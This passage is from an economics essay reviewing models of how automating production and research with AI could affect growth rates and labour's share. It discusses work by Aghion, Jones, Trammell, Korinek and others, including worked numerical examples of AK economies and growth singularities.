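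Aghion and colleagues also ask what would keep factor shares constant at every date, instead of only in the limit. The ratio of capital income to labour income stays constant only if b/(1−b), the ratio of automated to other tasks, grows at exactly 1−σ times the growth rate of capital per worker. They call this "very much a knife-edge condition". With σ at 0.5 and capital per worker growing by 2 per cent a year, the task ratio must grow by 1 per cent a year. Capital's share rises if the task ratio grows faster than that and falls if it grows more slowly.

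Meeting the condition does not deliver steady growth. When shares are constant and the workforce does not grow, the model implies

g_Y = g_Z + b g_K,

where g_Y, g_Z and g_K are the growth rates of output, ideas and capital. This is Zeira's equation for growth with b in place of capital's share, and it has the same flaw. If capital keeps pace with output, growth equals g_Z/(1−b), so it must speed up as b rises. With ideas growing at 1 per cent a year, growth is 2 per cent when machines do half the tasks and 4 per cent when they do three-quarters. In a simulation with Z growing by 2 per cent a year, Aghion and colleagues hold capital's share constant for 150 years and find that growth rises throughout, at an increasing rate.

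If Z grows steadily, the model can exactly match either steady growth or stable factor shares, but not both. It can match both if Z is constant, but only once nearly all tasks are automated.

A third simulation is meant to match the data more closely. Automation proceeds for 30 years, stops for 30 years, and then starts again, and Z grows by 0.4 per cent a year throughout. Growth and capital's share both rise during automation. When automation stops, growth drops quickly but capital's share falls slowly, so for a while the economy has a high capital share and slow growth. Aghion and colleagues say this looks "at least superficially similar" to the United States in recent years. They add that other parameter values would give a wide range of outcomes, including a future capital share that is higher instead of lower.

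The simulation only weakly resembles the United States record. Capital's share falls during a pause in the simulation, but in the United States labour's share has kept falling through more than two decades of slow growth. The simulation also fits only if automation stopped just when computers were spreading through offices and shops. Since nothing in the model determines when automation starts or stops, a suitable choice of dates could reproduce many different histories, and a match to one of them is little evidence for the model.

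### Trammell's reading

The strongest statement that the model succeeds is Philip Trammell's *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'* (2023), the other evaluation written for The Unjournal. Trammell scored the work 92 out of 100 and rated it worthy of a top journal. As he reads it, Aghion and colleagues mainly claim that standard growth theory can include automation in a way that explains the established facts and also allows for growth singularities.

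Trammell's argument starts from how little Uzawa's theorem explains. The theorem brings to mind workers who move ever faster beside machines that never change, though in reality it is mostly the machines that have changed. In the new model, progress consists entirely of machines doing more, yet it is still labour-augmenting. He thinks all but the most elementary introductions to growth theory should include the model.

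He was struck that a model in which machines take over almost every job without changing growth or the labour share is arguably also the most reasonable simple account of past automation. The mere existence of such a model would not be surprising, but he regards its being the most reasonable account of the past as a powerful argument that AI will bring only "more of the same" for the foreseeable future. The explosive half of the theory applies if machines take over the last tasks too, and Trammell and Korinek conclude in a later survey that fully automating production would break both Kaldor facts.

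Trammell also sees the model's slow rise in capital's share as a strength. He cites Thomas Piketty's 2014 evidence that capital's share and the ratio of capital to output have both risen over the long run. In a standard production function with fixed technology, the two can rise together only if σ between capital and labour is above one. Piketty accepted that σ is above one, though much other evidence suggests it is below one. A model with automation can fit both Piketty's evidence and a σ below one, because b can raise capital's share while tasks remain complements.

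The example with 100 workers shows how misleading the standard inference can be. If the number of automated tasks rises from 50 to 60 and capital from 400 to 600 units, the capital-output ratio rises from 1.25 to 1.32 and capital's share from 20 to 27 per cent. Capital per worker and the ratio of capital income to labour income both rise by half. An economist who assumed that technology had not changed would conclude that capital and labour were perfect substitutes, although the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is only 0.5.

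This is why Trammell dislikes the simulation with 30-year spells. He calls it an "awkward model-tweak", made to fit the textbook picture of shares that fluctuate without a trend. He thinks it obscures the model's explanation of a real trend, and he finds it unsurprising that irregular automation produces irregular growth and shares.

The model breaks the link between a rising capital share and a high σ, which is an important result whatever the historical trend turns out to be. It is less clear that the model explains the trend, because the timing is wrong. With a constant θ, capital's share rises fastest when machines do about half the tasks and levels off as b, the share of tasks they do, approaches one. For the labour share to start falling only around 2000, automation would have had to speed up late in the process. That would also have raised growth, but growth slowed.

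In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations of "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2023) wrote of Trammell and Benzell's points, "we agree with them all". This general reply does not show which version of the model they prefer, but they did not defend the 30-year spells. Trammell had also found a mistake in their proof of one of the singularity results. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, presents a new proof of that result by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The steady-growth results do not depend on either proof.

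### Whether an asymptotic match is enough

Kaldor's facts describe a particular century or so, so the model has to match them while b is still below one, not just in the limit. How well it matches them depends on how far automation had already gone when that period began. The table shows the example economy over a hundred years from different starting points. Its limiting growth rate is 2 per cent and its limiting capital share is one-third. In each case, capital has had time to adjust to earlier automation.

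| Automated share, start to end of century | Growth rate | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 82% | 1.8% to 1.9% | 8% to 22% |
| 80% to 93% | 1.9% to 1.9% | 21% to 28% |
| 90% to 96% | 1.9% to 2.0% | 27% to 31% |
| 95% to 98% | 2.0% to 2.0% | 30% to 32% |

The model passes the test on growth because A_L grows at a constant rate from the beginning, whatever the level of b. Even when machines do only half the tasks at the start, the growth rate rises by just a tenth of a percentage point in a hundred years, too little to detect amid the swings of individual decades. The model can reproduce a 17-fold rise in income without acceleration, an improvement on Zeira's model, which could not.

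Stable factor shares are harder for the model to match than steady growth. If machines did 90 per cent of the tasks at the start of the century, capital's share rises by about four percentage points, less than some of the swings in the historical series. If they did 80 per cent, it rises by about seven points, and if they did half, it nearly triples. Acemoglu found no trend in factor shares in about 80 years of American and French data, so the model fits only if automation was already close to complete early in the twentieth century.

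Automation does not get that far if it starts at the Industrial Revolution. If no tasks were automated in 1750 and firms automated 1 per cent of the remainder each year, machines would have done 78 per cent of tasks in 1900 and 92 per cent in 2000. Capital's share would have risen from about 20 to 28 per cent over the twentieth century. One could choose an earlier start by counting windmills and ploughs as automation, or argue that by 1900 machines had taken over most of the work on a list of tasks going back to 1750. Nobody has a measure of b good enough to rule this out, so the model's fit depends on an assumption about b that its defenders cannot check either.

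Slow improvement in ideas can keep capital's share steady for a limited time. In the economy that starts in 1750, if Z also grows by a third of a per cent a year during the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, it lowers capital's share about as fast as automation raises it, and the share stays roughly level from 1900 to 2000. Over the next hundred years, automation raises the share less because few tasks remain to be automated, and the share falls by about a fifth. The Kaldor facts would then reflect a temporary coincidence, with capital's share rising before it and falling afterwards.

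The model can produce exactly steady growth and stable factor shares at every date on one path. Ideas must grow at the rate g(1−b), slowing in proportion to the share of tasks left to people, 1−b, while b/(1−b) grows at the rate (1−σ)g. With 2 per cent growth and σ of 0.5, an economy that starts with half its tasks automated has 73 per cent automated after a century, and the growth rate of ideas falls from 1 per cent to 0.54 per cent. Steady growth is therefore possible long before automation is nearly complete. But ideas and automation must advance in this exact relationship, and the model has no mechanism to maintain it.

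The growth of A_K is a separate check on the model. In the economy that starts in 1750, A_K falls by only 0.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023, because b² rises slowly once most tasks are automated. Jones and Tonetti put the actual decline at 1.2 per cent a year. The direction is right, but if automation caused the whole decline, b must have been below about 65 per cent in 1950 and risen a great deal since. That is hard to reconcile with the high automated share that the simple model needs to keep capital's share steady.

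## What full automation of production does to growth and the labour share

In the task model, growth can stay steady and workers can keep most of the income even when machines do 99 tasks in every 100. That changes if machines take over the last task as well. The automated share b is then 1, a unit of capital can do anything a worker can, and output is Z(K + L). Capital soon far outweighs labour in this sum, so for practical purposes

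Y = ZK.

This is an AK economy. Capital grows at the rate sZ − δ, and if ideas improve at the rate g, output grows at the rate

g_Y = g + sZ − δ.

### From 2 per cent to 16 per cent

When machines do 99 per cent of the tasks, the example economy with 100 workers has about 2 million units of capital and produces about 670,000 units of output a year. Each automated task uses about 20,000 units of capital, and all 100 workers do the last task. If machines can also do that task, firms spread the capital over all 100 tasks and output triples to about 2 million. If the economy saves 21 per cent of output and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, annual growth rises from 2 per cent to 16 per cent, and output doubles in less than five years instead of 35.

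Growth then stays at 16 per cent as long as machines do not improve. This is very fast, but it is not an explosion of either type.

Labour's share falls from 67 per cent to almost nothing. The wage falls from about 4,500 units of output to 1, because a worker now adds no more output than one unit of capital. These numbers depend on how much capital it takes to replace a worker in the last task. If it took 1,000 units instead of one, growth would rise to only about 7 per cent and the wage would fall to about 590.

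### Steady ideas or rising ideas

If Z rises, growth accelerates without limit. Each doubling of Z doubles sZ, from 21 per cent to 42 and then to 84. Output is still finite at every date, so this is a Type I explosion. In his review of Aghion and colleagues, Trammell pointed out that this acceleration does not require ideas to grow at a constant rate. With a fixed number of researchers and ideas that get harder to find, Z grows ever more slowly but still passes any given level, and the growth rate of output rises with it.

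This creates a conflict within the model. Its simplest steady path requires ideas (Z) to be constant, which can match past growth but leads only to an AK economy. Growth can explode only if Z rises, and a steadily rising Z shrinks capital's share, so the model no longer fits the Kaldor facts as well.

One solution is for Z to start rising only when automation is complete. Trammell and Korinek suggest why it might. While labour limits output, innovators gain most from progress that augments labour, which in this model includes automation. Once machines can do everything, the best use of research is to make capital reproduce faster. This incentive is plausible, but it does not explain why computers and farm machinery improved so quickly while people were still needed.

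The conflict over Z could also be avoided if Z rose slowly throughout. Growth in Z of a third of a per cent a year could keep capital's share roughly level for a century. If Z kept rising at that rate after full automation, growth would go from 16 per cent to about 25 per cent over the next hundred years. That is by definition a Type I explosion, but most of the several hundred million-fold increase in output over that century would come from the initial jump to 16 per cent. The conflict over Z therefore matters more for whether the change counts as a Type I explosion than for how drastic it would be.

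Trammell and Korinek also present a model without this conflict, based on an idea of the economists Robin Hanson and Hiroaki Sasaki. Capital comes as equipment E, which people work with, or as robots R, which replace people. It takes c units of capital to build a robot that does one person's work:

Y = Z E^α (L + R/c)^(1−α).

While robots are too expensive to build, the production function is the ordinary Cobb-Douglas one. Growth is exactly steady and factor shares are exactly constant, even though Z keeps rising. But wages also rise, and eventually they make robots worth building. With α at one-third and capital worth three years of output, equipment earns 11.1 per cent a year, so firms start to build robots when one costs less than nine years' wages. If a robot costs 90 years' wages today and its price never falls, firms will start building robots in 115 years with wage growth of 2 per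 cent a year.

After that, firms divide capital between equipment and robots so that both earn the same return, and output becomes

Y = M (K + cL),

where M rises in proportion to Z. The economy is now on a Type I path, although no trend in technology has changed. With ideas growing by 1.33 per cent a year and the same saving and depreciation rates as before, growth is 2 per cent at the switch, 2.9 per cent 50 years later and 5.7 per cent after a century. Labour's share falls from 67 per cent to 40 and then to 10. The change is gradual because at first a robot is barely worth what it costs. If robots also got cheaper, it would be faster.

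So a single model can satisfy both Kaldor facts exactly and then produce explosive growth, with ideas improving at the same rate throughout. But it assumes an elasticity of exactly one between equipment and labour, and it leaves out the history of automation, because its machines take over no work until they can take over all of it. Aghion and colleagues' model, by contrast, explains how gradual automation could leave growth steady but has trouble with rising Z.

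### Why both facts break together, and what happens to wages

The main result does not depend on a particular model of tasks. In the revised version of their survey, which the *Annual Review of Economics* published in 2026, Trammell and Korinek ask what happens once capital is a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth alone. Perfect substitution is the simplest case:

Y = A_K K + A_L L.

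Here A_K is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Because capital produces more capital without needing more people, output grows quickly and labour's part of it becomes insignificant. Steady growth and stable factor shares, the two Kaldor facts, therefore both fail.

Labour's share also goes to zero if capital and labour are imperfect substitutes with an elasticity of substitution above one, but in that case wages rise. Suppose there are 100 workers and capital grows from 100 to 10,000 units, with both technology terms at 1. If capital and labour are perfect substitutes, labour's share falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent and the wage stays at 1. If the elasticity is 2, the share falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent and the wage rises from 2 to 11, because workers still contribute something that machines do not and each has far more machines to work with.

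Trammell and Korinek compare human-like robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages are unchanged once enough equipment has been built for everyone. If their skills differ, existing workers gain as a group, though those who compete most directly with the newcomers may lose.

Better robots can lower wages by drawing capital away from workers. Suppose one sector uses only robots and another uses workers with equipment. When robots improve, owners move capital into the robot sector until both sectors earn the same return, which leaves workers with less equipment. If equipment's share of income in the second sector is one-third, a doubling of robot productivity cuts wages by 29 per cent. At that share, wages rise only if labour-augmenting technology improves more than half as fast as robots do.

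*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (Trammell 2025) criticises an attempt by Korinek and Donghyun Suh to calculate where wages would settle. They fitted a production function to today's economy, then raised the elasticity of substitution until capital and labour were perfect substitutes, holding another parameter fixed. Trammell objects that there is no particular reason to hold that parameter fixed, and that other choices fit current data just as well and can give any wage. The same objection applies to the fall from 4,500 to 1 in the example economy. The fall in labour's share is much more robust, because it requires only that capital can keep raising output without people.

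### Machines that build machines

Rapid growth with a stable labour share is possible if machines replace people in making machines but not in making consumer goods. In *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, Ray and Mookherjee (2021) study the first half of this condition, whether robots can make more robots without human help.

In Ray and Mookherjee's main example, robots are made by combining machines with work, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5. However many machines there are, one person's work can make at most two robots. If a robot can do less than half of a person's work, it cannot replace itself. Firms then build no robots, growth stops in the long run, and labour keeps half of income. If a robot can do more than half, robots can multiply without human work, and a patient enough population will accumulate them without limit. Ray and Mookherjee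 prove that income then grows for ever and labour's share goes to zero, even without technical progress and with machines and work as complements in every industry. A low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour today therefore does not rule out this outcome.

Trammell and Korinek use the same idea to construct a case in which labour keeps its share. A fraction s of capital makes new capital without any labour, and the rest makes consumer goods with workers:

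dK/dt = sA_K K − δK, and C = ((1−s)K)^α L^(1−α).

Let α be one-third, A_K be 1, s be 21 per cent and δ be 5 per cent. Capital then grows by 16 per cent a year and consumption by a third of that, 5.3 per cent. Workers earn two-thirds of the income from consumer goods and 61 per cent of all income, and both shares stay constant. If A_K keeps rising, growth accelerates without limit but labour's share still doesn't change, so steady growth is the only one of the two Kaldor facts that fails.

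This case requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between capital and labour in consumer goods. Small departures from one matter because capital grows so fast, by about 3,000-fold in 50 years. If the elasticity is 1.1, labour's share of income from consumer goods falls from 67 to 49 per cent over those 50 years and continues towards zero. If it is 0.9, the share rises to 83 per cent, but consumption growth falls to 2.7 per cent and keeps slowing. Trammell and Korinek call the case a technical possibility and set it aside.

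Labour could also keep a share if people want some things that only people can provide. Ray and Mookherjee give live music and handmade pottery as examples. As everything else gets cheaper, the relative price of these goods rises without limit, but labour's share of income cannot exceed the share people spend on them. If buyers respond to the high prices by spending a smaller part of their income on these goods, labour's share still goes to zero. It stays positive if demand is inelastic, or if richer people keep moving their spending towards whatever machines have not yet taken over. Neither case requires an elasticity of exactly one, but both mean that automation of what people buy is never quite complete.

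### Land, energy and other fixed resources

Production needs land, minerals and energy as well as capital, and people cannot accumulate these without limit. Whether that prevents an explosion depends on how easily capital can stand in for them. Trammell and Korinek take as their main case a Cobb-Douglas function in which natural resources earn 5 per cent of income, slightly more than they do now. Once machines can replace all workers, capital's share rises to 95 per cent. Long-run growth then follows from the same formula as in Zeira's model:

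g_Y = g / (1 − 0.95) = 20g.

With capital's share at one-third, the same calculation gives 1.5g. Full automation therefore makes the multiplier about 13 times as large. If ideas improve by 1.33 per cent a year, long-run growth rises from 2 per cent to 27 per cent. Growth is no longer explosive in the strict sense, because it approaches a constant rate.

The economy takes a long time to get there because a 5 per cent resource share slows capital accumulation only slightly. The table compares two fully automated economies in which ideas improve by 1.33 per cent a year and output initially equals the capital stock.

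| Years since full automation | Growth without fixed resources | Growth with a 5% resource share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% |
| 50 | 37% | 21% |
| 100 | 76% | 24% |
| Long run | no limit | 27% |

For the first few decades, a Type I explosion would be hard to distinguish from fast exponential growth. Labour's share goes to zero in both cases. Fixed resources are worse for wages, because each additional robot leaves less land and energy for everyone else. If only capital-augmenting technology improves, wages fall in the long run when robots are perfect substitutes for people, and rise only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 20.

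If resources and capital are complements, growth eventually stops, and the owners of resources end up with nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek think resources are unlikely to limit growth in the foreseeable future, because they receive only a small share of income and the Earth gets more than 5,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people use. They add that the rare-earth metals in electronics are common in low concentrations, so getting more of them mainly takes energy.

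This reply is weaker at 16 per cent growth than at 2 per cent. If energy use rose in step with output, the economy would exhaust a 5,000-fold margin in about 53 years. The small share of income that goes to resources offers little reassurance either. If the elasticity of substitution between resources and everything else is 0.5 and resources now earn 5 per cent of income, more capital can raise output at most 20-fold. An economy growing at 16 per cent would reach that limit in less than 20 years if its growth didn't slow first. Trammell and Korinek note that estimates of this elasticity are often well below one over short periods, though higher over long ones. They infer that the resource share has stayed low only because people keep finding ways to use resources more efficiently. A fully automated economy would have to find such improvements much faster. Even so, a 20-fold rise in output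 over two or three decades would be a drastic break with the past.

### Who would do the saving

An AK economy grows only if people keep turning output into new capital. In *Evaluation 1 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, Benzell (2023) objects that neither standard theory of saving supports the constant saving rate that Aghion and colleagues assume. The shift of income from young savers to retired spenders could upset factor shares on the steady path, and in an AK economy it could also reduce growth itself. In earlier work, he and his co-authors found that such a shift could make later generations poorer. He compares the outcome to Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel*, where robots are highly productive but society stays poor because it invests too little.

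*Automation, stagnation, and the implications of a robot tax* (Gasteiger and Prettner, 2022) presents a model in which automation produces an AK economy, but wages are the only source of investment. Because automation holds wages down, investment cannot keep pace with a growing capital stock, and long-run growth is zero.

In the example economy, the saving rate would have to fall from 21 per cent to 5 per cent for growth to stop. If Z doubled, it would have to fall to 2.5 per cent. Trammell and Korinek argue that saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent an explosion if A_K keeps growing. They rely on the Euler equation, the condition for an investor to be content with how much to spend now and how much later. If r is the return on saving after depreciation, d is the rate at which the investor discounts the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get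 richer, then consumption grows at the rate

(r − d) / η.

When output equals the capital stock, r is 95 per cent a year. With d at 2 per cent and η at 2, the investor wants consumption to grow by about 46 per cent a year, which requires saving just over half of output. A saving rate of 21 per cent could therefore easily be too low. As machines improve, r and consumption growth rise without limit, while the saving rate stays close to one-half. It could fall towards zero only if η rose without limit as people got richer, so that they would no longer postpone consumption even for enormous returns.

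The Euler equation does not fully answer Benzell's objection, because it describes an investor who lives indefinitely or cares about heirs as much as about themselves. In his models and in Gasteiger and Prettner's, people may follow the same rule during their own lives, but each new generation starts with nothing except its wages. So the dispute is about whether anyone passes capital on. In Ray and Mookherjee's model, growth is unlimited as long as one group of households is patient enough, or cares enough about its descendants, to keep reinvesting. Many families, firms and endowments already hold capital for longer than a lifetime. Trammell and Korinek also cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on capital. If so, automation would raise saving. Benzell's objection is a good reason to doubt any particular growth rate, including 16 per cent,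 but growth would stop only if almost nobody reinvested.

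## What automated research adds, alone or with automated production

Full automation of production speeds up growth because capital can then produce more capital without workers. But in the examples so far, ideas either stood still or improved at a fixed rate regardless of the economy's size. If machines also do research, better ideas raise output, people invest part of the extra output in research equipment, and that equipment produces more ideas. Whether growth then explodes depends mainly on how fast ideas get harder to find.

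### The research equation

Charles Jones proposed the standard equation in 1995. If R is research effort, ideas grow at the rate

g_Z = c Z^(−β) R^λ, where c is a constant.

The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances, and is unrelated to the automated share b. If β is 1, doubling Z halves the growth rate that a given research effort can achieve. The exponent λ measures the return to doing more research at once. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by only 41 per cent, because some duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. With R held constant, the equation for Z has the same form as the earlier equation dZ/dt = Z^(1+φ), apart from a constant factor, with φ = −β.

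Ideas grow at a constant rate only if R^λ rises as fast as Z^β, so that

g_Z = (λ/β) g_R.

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. It needs a growing research effort, and in the long run a growing population. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year and λ/β is one-third, ideas improve by 1.33 per cent a year. In a Cobb-Douglas economy with a capital share of one-third, output per worker then grows by 2 per cent a year and factor shares stay constant. Both Kaldor facts therefore hold even though β is well above zero.

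The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate than either exponent because it only requires comparing the growth of technology with the growth of research effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate it at about one-third, so each doubling of technology takes eight times the research effort. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that the average ability of researchers has fallen as a larger share of the population has gone into research. A head count therefore overstates how much research effort has grown. Correcting for this raises λ/β to about three-fifths, so a doubling of technology takes only about three times the effort.

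Trammell and Korinek think the higher figure may fit AI better, because its owners can expand research by running more copies of the most capable model instead of hiring less able researchers.

### When machines do research and people make goods

Suppose capital takes over research while goods still need workers. If capital and labour are complements in making goods, output is roughly proportional to ZL. The capital stock grows with output, so research effort is also proportional to ZL, and the equation becomes

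g_Z ∝ Z^(−β) (ZL)^λ = Z^(λ−β) L^λ.

With a constant workforce, φ is now λ − β. The stock of ideas becomes infinite in finite time if λ is greater than β, and its growth slows if λ is smaller. Neither estimate of λ/β is above one, so on these figures automated research alone would not even sustain exponential growth without a growing population.

Automating research would still make growth faster. Trammell and Korinek find that if the population grows at rate n and λ/β is one-third, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of ideas from n/3 to n/2. If λ/β is three-fifths, the same formula gives a rise from 0.6n to 1.5n.

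The transition matters more than these long-run rates. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That stock has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that rate, ten more doublings would take a little over eight years and raise research effort roughly a thousandfold. If that increase were permanent, Z would eventually be about 10 times as high as it would otherwise have been with λ/β at one-third, and about 63 times as high with λ/β at three-fifths. Information processing equipment takes less than 2 per cent of American output, so spending on it could rise a long way before the size of the economy limited it.

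If λ exceeded β, growth would explode while people were still needed to make goods. Labour could then keep a share of income, and steady growth would be the only Kaldor fact that had to fail. The outcome depends on what kind of ideas research produces. If ideas raise the productivity of all inputs, as Z does, labour remains the scarce input and workers keep most of the income from making goods. If ideas only augment labour, machines become scarce instead, as they do when automation outpaces saving. Growth in the example economy would then level off at 16 per cent a year and labour's share would fall towards zero, so both Kaldor facts would fail without an explosion.

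Machines could take over research tasks gradually. Aghion and colleagues apply their task model to research, with an elasticity of substitution between research tasks, σ, below one. If machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining research tasks each year, effective research effort per researcher grows at the rate θ/(1−σ), as effective labour did in production. With θ at 1 per cent, σ at 0.5 and λ/β at one-third, this adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to the growth of ideas. Research could therefore have been gradually automated for generations without an explosion, just as production has. In his review of Aghion and colleagues, Trammell objected that they assume a pace for this process, though new technology presumably makes it possible. He noted that for some parameter values growth explodes once research drives its own automation.

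### The condition when capital also helps make goods

Capital already does part of the work of making goods, which strengthens the feedback. Let α be capital's exponent in production and ξ its exponent in research. With a constant population,

Y ∝ Z K^α and g_Z ∝ Z^(−β) K^ξ.

If the capital stock is proportional to output, then K ∝ Z K^α, and so K ∝ Z^(1/(1−α)). Putting this into the research equation gives

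g_Z ∝ Z^(ξ/(1−α) − β).

Growth explodes if ξ/(1−α) is greater than β, or equivalently if ξ/(β(1−α)) is greater than one. This ratio measures the strength of the feedback loop between ideas and capital. A 1 per cent rise in ideas leads to 1/(1−α) per cent more capital, and 1 per cent more capital supports a level of ideas that is ξ/β per cent higher. If the product of these two effects is above one, each percentage rise in ideas leads to a larger one.

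When machines do all the research, ξ equals λ. The table gives the strength of the loop for three values of capital's exponent in production: about one-third, as in the past; 0.95, when machines do all the work but natural resources earn 5 per cent of income; and one, when capital is the only input that matters.

| Capital's exponent in production (α) | λ/β = 1/3 | λ/β = 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.5: no explosion | 0.9: no explosion |
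| 0.95 | 6.7: singularity | 12: singularity |
| 1 | no limit: singularity | no limit: singularity |

If population grows steadily and the loop's strength is below one, automating research multiplies the long-run growth rate by 1/(1 − strength). The growth rate doubles when the strength is 0.5 and rises tenfold when it is 0.9, although the economy approaches the higher rate slowly.

With λ/β at three-fifths, α only has to exceed 0.4 for automated research to cause a singularity. The official American series that puts labour's share at 52.8 per cent leaves 47 per cent for everything else, but part of that is profit and rent on land, so the figure doesn't establish that α is above 0.4. The calculation also assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between capital and labour. If they are complements, labour limits output as capital accumulates, and the condition goes back to λ > β.

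The elasticity matters as much in research as in production. Aghion and colleagues show that with an elasticity of one, a singularity does not require full automation of either sector. For example, if machines do half of the tasks in production and half of those in research, so that α and ξ are both one-half, and β is also one-half, the loop has a strength of 2. If tasks are complements, the people who do the last few tasks limit output or research however much capital there is, so partial automation cannot produce a singularity in this way.

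Once machines do all production, little research automation is needed for a singularity in the Cobb-Douglas case. With α at 0.95 and λ/β at one-third, the loop reaches a strength of one when capital does only 15 per cent of research. Trammell and Korinek therefore conclude that a natural resource share of 5 per cent would not prevent a singularity. When machines did no research, the same resource share kept growth at a constant 27 per cent instead of letting it accelerate.

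### Full automation of research and production

When machines can do everything, growth always ends in a singularity in this model, however quickly ideas get harder to find. The case of α equal to one has a short derivation. Ignore depreciation, and let a constant fraction of capital do research. Capital and ideas then follow

dK/dt = sZK and dZ/dt ∝ Z^(1−β) K^λ.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives dZ/dK ∝ Z^(−β) K^(λ−1). Integrating this shows that Z^(1+β) ends up proportional to K^λ, so Z is proportional to K^(λ/(1+β)). The equation for capital therefore becomes

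dK/dt ∝ K^(1 + λ/(1+β)).

This has the same form as dZ/dt = Z^(1+φ), with φ equal to λ/(1+β). As long as more research helps at all, φ is positive, so a larger β delays the singularity but cannot prevent it.

If β is 1, λ is one-third and ideas initially improve by 1.33 per cent a year, the example economy reaches the singularity 43 years after full automation. The table compares its growth with that of an economy where machines do all production but ideas keep improving at 1.33 per cent a year.

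| Years since full automation | Growth, production only | Growth, production and research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 17% |
| 20 | 24% | 31% |
| 30 | 28% | 54% |
| 40 | 32% | 234% |

The ratio λ/β does not determine when the singularity would come. If β were 0.3 and λ were 0.1, which also gives a ratio of one-third, it would come after about 72 years. Evidence on the ratio can therefore support the claim that growth would explode but leave the timing very uncertain.

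Physical limits make the difference between the two columns less important than it appears. If energy use rose in step with output, it would reach the limit set by sunlight, 5,000 times current use, after about 30 years with automated research and about 36 without it. At these parameter values, automated production causes most of the departure from past growth.

If capital cannot easily replace natural resources, the resources' rising share of income could slow growth earlier. Growth keeps accelerating until that share exceeds λ/β, which is one-third by Bloom and colleagues' estimate and three-fifths by Ekerdt and Wu's. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect a substantial period of acceleration if both research and production are automated soon, even though growth would eventually slow.

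In his review of Aghion and colleagues' paper, Trammell wrote that the singularity under full automation "could have been the paper's headline result". He read it as a result about general AI because it needs no assumption about how quickly ideas get harder to find. Aghion and colleagues proved a condition for partial automation that implies this result, but never quite stated the implication.

Trammell found a mistake in their proof of that condition. They multiplied the growth rates of capital and ideas and tried to show, through a chain of inequalities, that the larger rate must exceed a positive power of Z, but the last step did not follow. Trammell supplied a correct proof of the condition. Jones suspected that a neater argument existed and used the problem to test AI models, until ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found one in December 2025.

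The new proof replaces K with k = K^(1−α) and Z with z = Z^β. Leaving depreciation aside, the two equations become

dk/dt ∝ z^(1/β) and dz/dt ∝ k^(ξ/(1−α)).

Neither variable now slows its own growth. The strength of the loop is the product of the two exponents, ξ/(β(1−α)). Combining the equations shows that the rate of increase of z is eventually at least a constant times z^η, where η is above one exactly when the strength of the loop is above one. In that case, z becomes infinite at a finite date. Depreciation does not change the result, because it rises only in proportion to k, while the feedback rises faster than that.

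The same parameters can therefore produce both the steady growth of the past and a singularity. With λ/β and α both at one-third, research effort growing by 4 per cent a year produces steady growth and constant factor shares. Replacing workers and researchers with capital then produces a Type II explosion, even if ideas are no easier or harder to find. The weak points are the elasticity of one and the assumption that research effort grew at a steady rate. Research effort has grown faster than population because an increasing share of people do research, and that share cannot rise for ever.

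### Software, hardware and links between research sectors

An average for the whole economy may be a poor guide to the research that machines would do first. Trammell and Korinek note that the efficiency of semiconductors has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that improves them. If other industries contributed nothing to that progress, λ/β for semiconductors is about 5. For software, they cite *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) estimate that the computation needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly than software efficiency, which implies that λ/β for software is above one.

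Software that runs virtual researchers is a special case, because doubling its efficiency doubles the number of researchers that the same chips can run. R is then proportional to Z even without more chips, so a ratio above one would be enough for an explosion. But software research has also benefited from advances elsewhere and from other inputs, such as the computers that researchers use for experiments. If these inputs grew quickly, the ratio overstates how much progress researchers caused by themselves.

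Trammell and Korinek also give reasons why λ and β might change when machines do the research. Human researchers have separate brains that exchange information slowly, whereas a larger budget could buy a larger, closely connected AI system, which would raise λ. An AI system might also combine more existing ideas at once than a person can, which would lower β. Aghion and colleagues distinguish this from the possibility that the easy discoveries have already been made. In their view, AI might be better at finding new ideas, but it would not increase the number available to find.

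Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the sectors in one semi-endogenous model that treats research as a network. Progress and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive, which creates a technological feedback loop. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates an economic feedback loop. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

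Feedback between sectors lowers the ratio λ/β needed for an explosion. Suppose, as a simplified example, that software and hardware have the same β and λ, machines do all the research in both, and the number of virtual researchers is proportional to software efficiency times hardware efficiency. If only software improves, an explosion requires λ/β to be above one. If both improve together, with efficiency Z in each, the number of researchers grows with Z² and the condition becomes 2λ > β, so a ratio above one-half is enough. With a ratio of three-fifths, neither sector could explode alone, but the two together would. If a third equally automated sector raised output in proportion to Z, and the economy spent the extra output on more chips, the threshold would fall to one-third.

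In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrate to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in the other sectors produce a singularity within six years. Software's very high initial growth rate helps explain the speed. In the simple equation for ideas, a φ of 0.24 leads to a singularity in six years if software efficiency initially doubles every year, but in more than 300 years if ideas initially improve by 1.33 per cent a year.

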